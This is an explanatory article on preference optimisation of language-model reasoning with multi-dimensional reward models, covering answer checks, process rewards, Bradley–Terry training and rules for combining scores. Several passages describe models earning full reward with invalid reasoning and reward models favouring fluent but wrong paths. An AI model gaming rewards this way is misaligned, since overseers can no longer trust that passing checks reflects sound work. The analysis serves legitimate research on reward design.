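# Preference optimisation of reasoning paths with a multi-dimensional reward model

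## Why score reasoning on several qualities instead of checking the answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. On a hard question, current models usually write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps are called the reasoning path, chain of thought or reasoning trace. To improve them, developers have the model attempt many questions, give each attempt a reward (a number rating its quality), and adjust the model so that attempts with high rewards become more probable. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer passes a check. A multi-dimensional reward model instead scores the path itself, rating several qualities separately, such as relevance to the question and coherence.

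Checking only the final answer can reward invalid reasoning. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 that the numerator and denominator share. It gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A check of the final answer still gives full reward, and training then makes the model more likely to strike out shared digits.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe six kinds of flawed reasoning that they found alongside correct answers from a small model trained on answer checks. They use this cancellation to illustrate one kind. The most common kind, with 34 of the 131 instances they counted, was an algebraic step whose conditions the model never verified, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 21 instances, the correct expression appeared after some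 confused steps, without any derivation.

Estimates of how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning depend on the judge. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to review three other models' correct-answer responses to a set of mathematics problems, and it flagged 20–40% of them as flawed. When they trained a model on answer checks alone, its accuracy rose while the flagged share stayed near 30%. They also found that many model judges are too strict, treating an unsimplified fraction as an error, so such figures may be too high. Mang and colleagues tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. They had chosen those questions because every correct answer from their small model had rested on unsound reasoning, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary questions.

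### The training cycle

The policy is the language model being trained. A reward model scores the policy's text for training, and can be either another model or a formula. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

In each round of training, the policy generates several responses to a question, and the reward model scores each one. The developers pair a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. An algorithm such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The updated policy generates the responses for the next round.

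Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, ran the whole cycle four times on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each round, their policy, Llama-2-70B-Chat, wrote 30 solutions per problem, from which they drew 10 pairs per problem, or about 55,000–60,000 pairs per round. Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Pang and colleagues link the shrinking gains to the fixed set of questions. Each pair consisted of a "chosen" solution with the correct answer and a "rejected" one with a wrong answer. Because they scored solutions only by comparing the final answer with the known one, a solution that reached the correct answer by luck could be chosen.

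*From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sampling and pairing but changes how responses are scored. Its Dimension-level Reward Model (DRM) rates each of 20 responses on three qualities. Confidence measures the probability the policy assigned to its own words. Relevance measures how well the reasoning path fits the question, any supplied documents and the answer. Coherence is a judge model's rating of the path's logic and prose. The response with the highest weighted total becomes the chosen one, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one. This selection does not require the known answer.

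### Answers, steps and dimensions

| Supervision | What it scores | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | The final answer | A known answer and a program that compares | The path |
| Process reward model | Each step | Step boundaries, and labels for the steps | Faults that the labels do not define |
| Dimension-level scores | The whole path, once per quality | A judge or formula for each quality, and a rule for combining them | A direct test of truth |

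The case for a verifiable reward is strong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this kind of training, points out that a program decides the reward, so there is no second neural network for the policy to exploit. The policy can also find its own way to the answer, which matters when nobody can easily demonstrate the right path. But this kind of reward requires known answers in a recognisable form. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls answer matching "simple but brittle" because a correct solution in an unexpected format can fail the comparison.

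An answer check also provides no training signal when the responses to a question are all right or all wrong, which is common. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual reinforcement-learning method here, compares each response's reward with the average of its group instead of using pairs. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. Pang and colleagues' method has the same problem because it needs both a right and a wrong answer to build a pair.

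Right-or-wrong rewards give no signal when every response in a group gets the same score, which can happen in almost all groups. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that answered 0.08% of GSM8K questions correctly under one prompt. At that rate, a group of eight samples is all wrong with probability 0.994, and only about 40 of 6,400 groups would carry any signal. A better prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which about 80% of groups carry signal. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards. With k correct responses among G, the strength of the signal follows √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight, that is 0 when the responses are all right or all wrong, 0.33 when one is right and 0.5 at an even split.

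A lucky correct answer gets more weight when nearly all the responses in a group are wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct response is weighted by the square root of the ratio of wrong responses to right ones. The only correct response among eight therefore gets a weight of about 2.6, even if the policy guessed it, compared with 1 in an evenly split group.

Better models still have this problem, but more often because every path in a group is correct. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that all-correct groups became more common after training and with larger models, while all-wrong groups became rarer. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies, one of which is to detect the unanimous groups and sample again. Resampling keeps the update from being wasted, but it makes no use of the differences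 between the paths in those groups.

Wang and colleagues give an example of two paths that reach the same correct answer through reasoning of different quality. The question asks which of two assistant replies is better. One reply declines to give the home address of a named woman in New Zealand, and the other supplies an address. Both paths correctly pick the refusal. The first, drawn at random from the correct paths, contains a long argument that supplying the address is slightly better because it offers some information, followed by a reversal. In the second, which DRM selected, the reasoning is that the address is suspiciously specific and probably invented. An answer check gives both paths the same reward, whereas DRM can rank them. DRM can also rank two wrong responses, though a high rank among wrong responses does not make a path sound.

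Process reward models give more detailed feedback, but labelling individual steps takes work. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution. They asked annotators to mark the first major mistake, defined as a step that contained incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. They discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

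Uesato and colleagues' results support the worry about answer checks. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Among the right answers, annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's reasoning paths and 11.4% of the second's. The ranges around both figures, which depend on whether one rater or two had to object, are wide and overlap. When a process reward model, which learns from step labels, picked the best of 96 solutions, 3.5% of the correct ones contained a faulty step. The figure was 4.4% for an outcome reward model, which scores a whole response with one number and was trained only on whether final answers were right. Step labels therefore improved little on a learned outcome score for grade-school arithmetic, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this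 may be peculiar to the dataset.

GSM8K solutions put each step on its own line. Less structured text has no such divisions, and the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to draw them: some systems score every token, some merge neighbouring steps, and some split the text according to the model's confidence. Developers also disagree about what a step's label should mean. It can record whether the step itself is correct or how likely the step is to lead to a correct answer. An unsound shortcut can score well on the second measure.

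Wang and colleagues also object that process reward models miss errors that arise between steps when each step is fine alone. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the survey's own definition gives the model all the earlier steps along with the current one. The model therefore has the information it needs to detect a contradiction, though whether a particular model does so has to be tested.

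Scoring a whole reasoning path on several qualities requires neither step boundaries nor known answers, which makes it attractive for open-ended tasks. But the scores depend on the models that produce them. DRM takes its relevance scores from a model built to rank documents and its coherence scores from an outcome reward model. Neither model solves the problem and compares the result, so a path that is confident, on topic and well written can score well even if it contains a false step.

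### Reliable and preference-aligned

Reliability and preference alignment are easily confused. A reasoning path is reliable if its steps are valid and lead to true answers. It is preference-aligned if people, or models that stand in for them, prefer it to the alternatives. A method that gets one question right can be trusted on others only if its steps are valid. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but striking out the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3.

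Reasoning can be correct without being what readers prefer, and the reverse is also true. Readers may prefer a smoother derivation to a correct but cramped one, or choose a tidy proof with a dropped minus sign because they didn't check the algebra. Their preferences also cover things unrelated to correctness, such as how much explanation they want.

In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on answer checks and another with added rewards for useful, concise steps. They then showed three experts 200 pairs of responses in which both answers were right. The experts preferred the second policy's paths for conciseness in 72% of cases, for clarity in 65.5% and for logical coherence in 59.5%. Experts therefore see differences that an answer check misses, although their preference was strongest on conciseness and weakest on logic. Because both answers were always right, the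 comparison cannot show how often the experts would have favoured a well-written wrong path over a clumsy right one.

DRM's training data mixes the two aims. Wang and colleagues sample responses to questions from RewardBench 2, a collection of preference data, where the task is to pick the better of two replies. In the home-address case, the "correct" answer is a recorded judgement about which reply is better, so a policy that gets such questions right has learned to agree with such judgements.

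### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The scores reflect preferences because the reward model is trained on them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes such models as proxies for human preference. Annotators read two responses to a prompt and pick one, though some developers use language models instead because annotators' time is expensive. The reward model must learn from many such choices to score a single response.

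The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that an annotator picks A with probability 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the annotator picked B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes A's score down and B's up.

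Training on comparisons uses only the difference between two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 give the same prediction and loss as any other pair with the same difference. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, and a score of 2.0 does not mean "correct". If annotators compared only responses to the same prompt, the training also doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Liu and colleagues' survey contrasts this with reward models trained on right-or-wrong labels, which estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

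The size of the score difference measures how far judges agree, which is not the same as how much better one response is. If 82 judges in 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.5. If 60 in 100 prefer A, the best difference is about 0.4. When one path has a fatal error that only some judges notice, 60 in 100 might choose the sound path. When two paths are equally sound but one has ugly formatting, 95 in 100 might choose the neat one. The formatting would then produce a gap of about 2.9, some seven times the gap for the error.

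The loss does not measure truth. A reward model can learn to detect invalid steps if the annotators' choices depend on them and the model can recognise them. It will learn to rely on length, tone or polish just as readily wherever those predict the choices.

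## What does each dimension measure?

DRM scores a reasoning path using four pieces of text: the question (Q), any material supplied with it (D), the reasoning path itself (R) and the answer (A). D might be a set of retrieved documents or, in a preference question, the two replies the policy has to compare. Confidence depends on R and A. Relevance measures how R relates to each of Q, D and A. Coherence is assessed on R as a piece of writing that responds to Q and D.

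An invented example helps show what each score measures. A user asks whether a town's library or its museum opened first, and supplies a document that dates the library to 1911 and the museum to 1908. In one path, the model copies both dates correctly and concludes that the museum opened first. In another, it misreads 1908 as 1918 and concludes that the library opened first. Both paths are short and tidy, and each conclusion follows from the dates in its path.

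### Confidence

The confidence score uses the logarithms of the probabilities that the policy gave its own tokens:

$$\text{Confidence} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \log p_t \; + \; \sum_{t \in A} \log p_t$$

Here |R| is the number of tokens in the path, and p is the probability the policy gave a token, given everything before it. A token with probability 1 contributes 0, one with probability 0.95 contributes −0.05, and one with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69. Scores closer to zero mean higher confidence. Computing this dimension doesn't require a judge model.

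Suppose the policy writes the correct path with an average of −0.20 per token and then answers "museum" with probability 0.95. The score is −0.25. If it writes the misread path with an average of −0.18 and answers "library" with probability 0.97, the score is −0.21, so the wrong path scores higher. The formula does not compare the path with the document. Once the path contains "1918", the policy gives "library" a high probability because it is the natural continuation.

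Wang and colleagues describe confidence in their introduction as measuring whether the reasoning "remains faithful to the question and supporting context", but in their method section as measuring whether the model is certain about its output. The formula computes certainty, which could still be a useful sign of faithfulness if policies are less certain when they depart from their sources.

The paper's selection test gives mixed evidence on whether confidence indicates a correct answer. The researchers sampled several paths per question, picked the most confident one and checked its answer. On RewardBench 2, this did slightly worse than picking at random for all three policies; for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 65.4%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the same policy's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.4%, while Qwen3-8B's barely changed.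 The answer format may explain part of the difference. A RewardBench 2 answer is the digit 1 or 2, and a path that has argued for reply 1 makes "1" nearly certain whether or not reply 1 is better, so the answer term hardly distinguishes good paths from bad ones.

Wang and colleagues average over the path so that the score does not penalise exploratory reasoning. If they summed instead, a path of 400 tokens at −0.2 each would score −80 and a path of 100 such tokens would score −20, so the shorter path would win on length alone. But averaging also reduces the effect of a single low-probability token. If 39 tokens have probability 0.9 and one has 0.2, the average log-probability is −0.14, compared with −0.11 if all 40 had 0.9. In a path of 400 tokens, the low-probability token shifts the average by less than 0.004, even if it is a date on which the whole answer depends.

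The answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which is meant to encourage decisive output. This sum is the log-probability of the answer's exact wording, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has probability 0.95, "museum" scores −0.05 as a single token and "The museum opened first" scores −0.21 as four, although the two answers mean the same. An answer of 500 tokens would score about −26, so a path average of −0.20 would hardly matter beside it. Some of the penalty reflects the choice of wording rather than doubt about the facts. When there are many good ways to phrase an answer, the policy spreads its probability over them, so each one scores lower.

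Summing is defensible because an average can hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If the policy gives "museum" a probability of 0.5 and the other three words 0.99 each, the log-probabilities sum to −0.72, close to the −0.69 for "museum" alone. Their average is −0.18, the same as if every word had a probability of about 0.83. Wang and colleagues also keep answers short by requesting a single digit on preference questions and "one or a few words" on document questions. For a one-token answer, summing and averaging give the same result. The length penalty would become serious if someone applied the formula to essays or advice, open-ended tasks where scoring without a known answer is most attractive.

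Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonGRM*, use nearly the same measurements under other names. Their reward model writes out its reasoning before choosing between two replies. To select reasoning paths to train it on, they multiply the mean token probability of the path by the mean token probability of the answer. They call the first factor "self-consistency", meaning coherent reasoning without erratic detours, and the second "validity", meaning that the path leads to the correct outcome. Neither factor measures correctness, which they check in an earlier step by discarding every path whose answer differs from the known one.

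Averaging over the answer removes DRM's length penalty. Averaging probabilities instead of logarithms also means that a very unlikely token lowers the score less. With nine tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.001, the mean probability is 0.81, whereas averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.46. Whichever of these names is used, the score reflects how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it.

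### Relevance

The relevance score combines three links, which connect the reasoning to the question, the supplied material and the answer. One text entails another if the second follows from the first, a relation studied in natural language inference. Wang and colleagues want the question to entail the reasoning, so that the path helps answer it, and the reasoning to entail the answer, so that the path leads there logically. For the supplied material, they look for semantic relevance, or closeness of meaning, to the reasoning. They treat each link as a ranking task and score it with the document-ranking model Qwen3-8B-Reranker.

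The misread path does well on all three links. It addresses the question, its conclusion follows from its dates, and its wording is nearly identical to the document's, with one digit changed. A judge might notice that digit, but two sentences can be close in meaning and still disagree. For example, "The museum opened in 1908" and "The museum opened in 1918" give different dates for the same event.

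The link from reasoning to answer comes closest of the three to a check of logic. It can reveal when the reasoning in a path supports a different answer from the one given. But entailment doesn't require true premises. "All fish are mammals, and a trout is a fish" entails the false conclusion "A trout is a mammal". Paths also tend to state the answer in their last sentence, which entails the answer regardless of the earlier steps. In the path that strikes out the 6s in 16/64, "so the fraction equals 1/4" entails the answer 1/4 whether or not the cancellation is valid.

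Entailment is an odd requirement for the link from question to reasoning, because a question asserts very little and so entails very little. "Which opened first?" does not entail that the museum opened in 1908. A strict entailment test would favour paths that restate the question over paths that add a fact needed to answer it. The stated aim, that the path should contribute to answering the question, is looser and suits a reranker better, since rerankers are normally used to match text to a query. "Relevance" is therefore a fair name for what the reranker is likely to measure, while "entailment" is too strong a term.

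### Coherence

Wang and colleagues define coherence as the "logical consistency, fluency and overall quality" of the path. They measure it with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual, an outcome reward model, giving it the question and any supplied material as the prompt and the reasoning path as the reply. A path could lose points for contradicting itself or for clumsy prose, and a reader can't tell which from the single score. The paper's introduction describes coherence more narrowly, as a penalty for self-contradiction.

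For this judge, Wang and colleagues cite HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human annotators' preferences. The score therefore probably reflects whatever made those annotators prefer one reply to another, including fluency. Reasoning paths are also unusual text for such a judge. A false start followed by a correction can be a sign of careful reasoning in a path but looks like a defect in a finished reply.

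In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues say that outcome reward models may give high scores to correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, because they do not explicitly assess the reasoning. This objection also applies to the reward model that DRM uses as a judge. DRM tries to address it by submitting the reasoning path itself for scoring, but the judge still applies standards that it learned from preferences between replies.

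Even so, the coherence score seems to carry a good deal of information about correctness. When Wang and colleagues picked the path with the highest coherence score, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 78.6% on RewardBench 2 and from 45.3% to 61.4% on HotpotQA. Qwen3-8B, which was already more accurate, gained less than one point on each benchmark. Smooth prose and a lack of contradictions seem unlikely to explain the larger gains.

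On RewardBench 2, the judge receives two replies and a path that argues for one of them. A simple alternative explanation is that a model trained to predict which replies people prefer can give a higher score to a path that argues for the preferred reply, whether or not the argument is coherent. On HotpotQA, the judge has the documents and may detect when a path misstates them. It might detect the misread museum date this way, but if it misses the wrong digit, it has little basis for scoring the two paths differently.

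Wang and colleagues claim that DRM is interpretable, and they criticise process reward models as black boxes whose scores are hard to diagnose. Yet the coherence score, which has 0.7 of the total weight in their main experiments, is also the unexplained output of a large neural network. A developer cannot tell from a low coherence score whether the cause was a contradiction, a factual error or the style.

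### Other sets of criteria

Researchers were scoring written reasoning before they used such scores for training. Wang and colleagues cite two forerunners from 2023: ROSCOE, by Golovneva and colleagues, a suite of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, and ReCEval, by Prasad and colleagues, which evaluates reasoning chains for correctness and informativeness. They criticise both works for not establishing whether a model could learn from the scores. Training is also a harder test of a metric than sorting existing paths, because the score has to remain meaningful while the policy changes its writing to raise it.

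Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, object that earlier criteria were fragmentary. Some covered only individual steps, some only length, and some described the structure of a path without saying what made it good. Their ME² principle has four criteria:

- Macro-efficiency: the path avoids needless branches, restarts and repeated checks.
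- Macro-effectiveness: the path as a whole stays on the problem and connects its parts logically.
- Micro-efficiency: individual steps are free of padding and repetition.
- Micro-effectiveness: individual steps are valid, without contradictions, unsupported claims or wrong arithmetic.

To apply these criteria, Zhang and colleagues split a path into steps and have a language model link each step to the earlier ones it depends on, producing a graph in which lines of reasoning can branch and merge. For the macro criteria, the judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compares summaries of two such graphs. For the micro criteria, it compares the full text of the steps on the main route to each answer, so it may miss an error on a side branch. The judge merges its four verdicts into one overall preference. The Thinking Reward Model learns from these preferences and returns a single score, so the four criteria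 affect its training labels but are not reported separately in its output.

Micro-effectiveness explicitly includes errors that DRM does not score separately. But Zhang and colleagues trained the model only on paths with verified correct answers, so that it would learn about the quality of reasoning without duplicating an answer check. The training data therefore included no paths like the misread one, in which a false step leads to a wrong answer, and the model's score for such a path would be an extrapolation.

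Criteria can also take the form of a prompt. For a comparison method in Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, a judge model rates a whole reasoning path on a five-level scale after considering five aspects:

1. whether the path understands what the user wants;
2. whether it identifies the relevant requirements, constraints and context;
3. whether it develops a coherent and useful line of reasoning;
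4. whether it avoids unsupported assumptions, hallucinations and irrelevant material;
5. whether it is logically consistent and helps to produce a good answer.

The prompt forbids the judge from evaluating the final answer or rewarding length for its own sake. The judge gives one rating for all five aspects, so doing well on the user's intent can offset an invented fact.

Liu and colleagues' main method replaces this general list with a checklist for each question. GPT-4o receives a better and a weaker answer and infers what the better one took into account. The checklists have about five items each. In a sample of 5,000 items, 18.5% concerned grounding in the context, 17.2% adapting to the user, and 7.3% checking evidence and facts. The fact-checking items also describe a behaviour, such as "assumption validation", so a path can earn credit for discussing its assumptions even if it gets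 them wrong.

Conciseness is a narrower criterion, and it can conflict with checking. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, score mathematical solutions from 0.1 to 1 for avoiding repetition, leaving out irrelevant steps and using few tokens. They had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score concise and redundant versions of solutions, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the scores. Their conciseness score counts only when the final answer is correct. Their scoring instructions list "additional confirmation or verification" as a sign of repetition, so a solution could lose points for substituting the result back into the equation. ME² is less severe because it accepts verification that guides later steps.

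When a question includes an image, the criteria also have to cover how accurately the model interprets the image. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, a reward model that scores whole replies to questions about images. It has 21 dimensions, such as object location, object counting and geometry, and selects the three most relevant to each question. The dimensions are partly meant to separate perception errors from reasoning errors. Asked whether a cup is to the left of a plate, a model may get the objects' positions wrong, or get them right and still draw the wrong conclusion. DRM has no separate score for the textual equivalent of a perception error, such as the misread museum date, where the inference is sound but its input is wrong.

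| Set of criteria | What it scores | Criteria | What a judge needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | Reasoning path and answer | Confidence, relevance, coherence | The policy's probabilities; no dimension requires a fact check |
| ME² | Reasoning path | Efficiency and effectiveness, for the whole path and for each step | Subject knowledge, to judge whether steps are valid |
| Generic trajectory prompt | Reasoning path | Intent, requirements, useful reasoning, no unsupported claims, consistency | Factual knowledge, to recognise hallucinations |
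| VL-MDR | Whole reply to a question about an image | 21 dimensions of perception, reasoning, subject knowledge and safety | The image, and often subject knowledge |
| Conciseness reward model | Mathematical solution | Little repetition, relevant steps, few tokens | Enough mathematics to see which steps are needed |

### Which criteria need outside knowledge?

A program can measure length and exact repetition from the text alone, and confidence from the policy's probabilities. A judge can look for contradictions by comparing parts of the path with each other. Checking grounding also requires the source, for example to compare a date in the path with the document, or a description with the image. A fully grounded path can still be false, because the document may be wrong.

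Logical validity depends on rules that the path may never state. The text "the 6s cancel, leaving 1/4" contains no contradiction and its conclusion is true, so a judge has to know that cancelling applies to common factors, not shared digits, to see the fault. Factual truth can depend on information that appears in neither the question nor the path. If the user had supplied no document, a judge would need to know the museum's history or look it up to tell whether 1908 or 1918 was correct.

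None of DRM's dimensions tests truth directly. Confidence depends on the policy's own probabilities, so a false claim that the policy rates as highly probable can score as well as a true one. Relevance compares pieces of text with one another. The coherence judge may be able to detect an error, but nothing requires it to check for one, and its score combines any penalty for errors with its assessment of the prose. A direct test would compare a claim with an independent source or check a step by a rule, such as by redoing the arithmetic.

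In their GRPO experiments, Wang and colleagues do give the judge model the known answer, joining it to the reasoning before scoring so that the judge can assess the reasoning more accurately. The judge could then notice that a path argues for the library when the known answer is the museum. The known answer would help much less with a faulty path that reaches the right answer, such as the one for 16/64.

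## How are several scores turned into one preference?

To build a preference pair, developers have to decide which of two reasoning paths is better. This is hard when one path scores higher on coherence and the other scores higher on relevance. A combining rule is a formula that turns several scores into one number or ranking. Different rules can put different paths first, even when they are applied to the same scores.

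An invented example with four paths for the same question shows how. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Path | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | What the path contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Fluent reasoning, wrong answer |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Sound reasoning, correct answer |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 | A subtle error that makes the answer wrong |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Sound but hesitant reasoning, correct answer |

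### Putting the scores on a common scale

DRM's scores are in different units, and confidence has no lower limit. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 500-token answer adds about −26 to the confidence score and a 100-token answer adds about −5. With a weight of only 0.1, confidence would still separate these two responses by about 2. If relevance runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.2, it can separate them by at most 0.2. Confidence would then decide the ranking despite having the smallest weight.

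Wang and colleagues therefore normalise each dimension within the group of paths sampled for a question. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, the normalised score of path i on dimension d is

$$z_i^d = \frac{s_i^d - \mu^d}{\sigma^d},$$

where μ is the group's average score on that dimension and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. In the example, coherence has an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.127, so A's 0.95 becomes 1.57.

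There is some evidence that normalising each dimension separately helps. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chat model with a three-dimensional reward. When they instead normalised all the dimensions together, using one average and standard deviation, the model's length-corrected win rate against a reference model fell by about 4 percentage points and its replies became about a third longer.

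Normalisation can also give a trivial difference on one dimension as much weight as a large difference on another. If the four relevance scores were 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71, they would become −1, 1, −1 and 1.

The order of two paths can even depend on the other paths in the group. With DRM's weights, C scores 0.02 after normalisation and B scores −0.16. If two garbled paths join the group, each scoring 0.2 on confidence, 0.7 on relevance and 0 on coherence, they widen the spread of the coherence scores, so C's lead on coherence counts for less. B then ranks above C, with 0.58 to C's 0.54, although neither path has changed.

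Outliers can also destabilise training. In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a batch of 256 rewards in which 255 are 1 and one is 0. Normalisation turns the 0 into about −16 and each 1 into 0.06. They set normalised values to zero if they are more than three standard deviations from the average. This steadies training, but in their example the model then learns nothing from the only mistake in the batch. Outliers are less extreme in small groups, because no score in a group of n can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average. For DRM's 20 samples, the limit is about 4.4.

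### The weighted sum

DRM multiplies each normalised score by a weight and adds the results:

$$S_i = 0.1\,z_i^{\text{confidence}} + 0.2\,z_i^{\text{relevance}} + 0.7\,z_i^{\text{coherence}}$$

The scores in the example already share a scale, so the weights can apply to them directly:

- A: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.845
- B: 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.710
- C: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.735
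- D: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.620

Normalising first gives 0.89, −0.16, 0.02 and −0.75, which ranks the paths in the same order. DRM pairs the top path with the bottom one, so the policy would learn to prefer path A, which is fluent but wrong, to path D, which is correct.

The weights determine how much a lead on one dimension offsets a deficit on another. A's lead of 0.25 over B on coherence adds 0.175 to its total relative to B's, while its deficit of 0.3 on relevance subtracts only 0.06. Changing the weights can put any of the four paths first. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 put B first with 0.74, weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 put C first with 0.705, and scoring on relevance alone puts D first.

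Wang and colleagues chose their weights by grid search, which means trying many combinations on a validation set and keeping the best. Three weights that add up to 1, set in steps of 0.1, give 66 combinations. They judged each one by how often the top-scoring path had the correct answer, so the search seems to need some known answers, even though scoring a new path does not.

The gain from the search was small. On RewardBench 2, the chosen weights beat equal weights by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points across the three policies. Compared with coherence alone, they scored 0.02 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.11 higher for Qwen3-8B, and 0.19 lower for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. So confidence and relevance added almost nothing to the coherence judge for picking correct answers on this benchmark.

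The best weights also differed between models. On HotpotQA, they were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues call these differences slight, though the second set gives no weight to the dimension that gets most of the weight in their main experiments. They defend their fixed weights as a balanced choice that performs close to the best setting for each model. The results support this, since even equal weights came within 0.4 points of the fixed ones on HotpotQA. But if very different weights select correct answers about equally often, the search is weak evidence of how much each quality matters to good reasoning.

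### Ranking by the worst dimension

In a weighted sum, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. In *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to this for questions about images. A model may misread a diagram and then reason flawlessly from the misreading, and its high score for logic can hide the error in the total. Their system, MMS-PRM, ranks paths mainly by their lowest score.

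MMS-PRM generates its own dimensions. For each training question, a model that reads both images and text uses sample reasoning to propose up to five criteria. An algorithm then groups similar criteria into a tree, with broad ones, such as visual grounding, at the top and narrow ones, such as referring to the right bar in a chart, further down. For each step of a new path, the system picks a broad criterion, generates narrower ones and drops any whose meaning differs too much from the broad one. A judge model scores the step from 1 to 10 on each remaining criterion, and the system rescales each score s to between 0 and 1 using (s − 1)/9.

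This rescaling does not depend on the other paths in the group, so adding a garbled path cannot change the rescaled scores of the rest. But it doesn't correct for a judge that marks one criterion more strictly than another. That matters a great deal when the lowest score decides the preference, because that score will often come from the most strictly marked criterion.

To combine the scores v on M dimensions, Lv and colleagues compare them with ideal values z*:

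$$g(v) = -\max_j\,(z_j^* - v_j)\; - \;\rho\sum_{j=1}^{M}(z_j^* - v_j), \qquad \rho = 0.1$$

The first term, known as Chebyshev scalarisation, is the largest shortfall from the ideal. The second adds a tenth of the total shortfall, which makes it the "augmented" version. With an ideal of 1 on every dimension, the example gives:

| Path | Largest shortfall | Total shortfall | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (relevance) | 0.75 | −0.5 − 0.075 = −0.575 |
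| B | 0.4 (confidence) | 0.90 | −0.4 − 0.090 = −0.490 |
| C | 0.3 (confidence and relevance) | 0.85 | −0.3 − 0.085 = −0.385 |
| D | 0.8 (confidence) | 1.30 | −0.8 − 0.130 = −0.930 |

C comes first, despite its wrong answer, because it has no low score. D is correct but comes last because its confidence is low. Lv and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a failure on any one dimension makes the whole path invalid. This is reasonable for grounding and logic, but a hesitant path can still be valid, so how well the rule works depends on which dimensions are chosen.

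Ranking paths by their lowest score has one advantage over a weighted sum, which is that it can put a balanced path first when no weighted sum would. Suppose three paths score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two dimensions. With any weights that sum to 1, the balanced path totals 0.45 and at least one of the others totals 0.5 or more. Ranking by the lowest score puts the balanced path first because its lowest score is 0.45, while the others' is 0.

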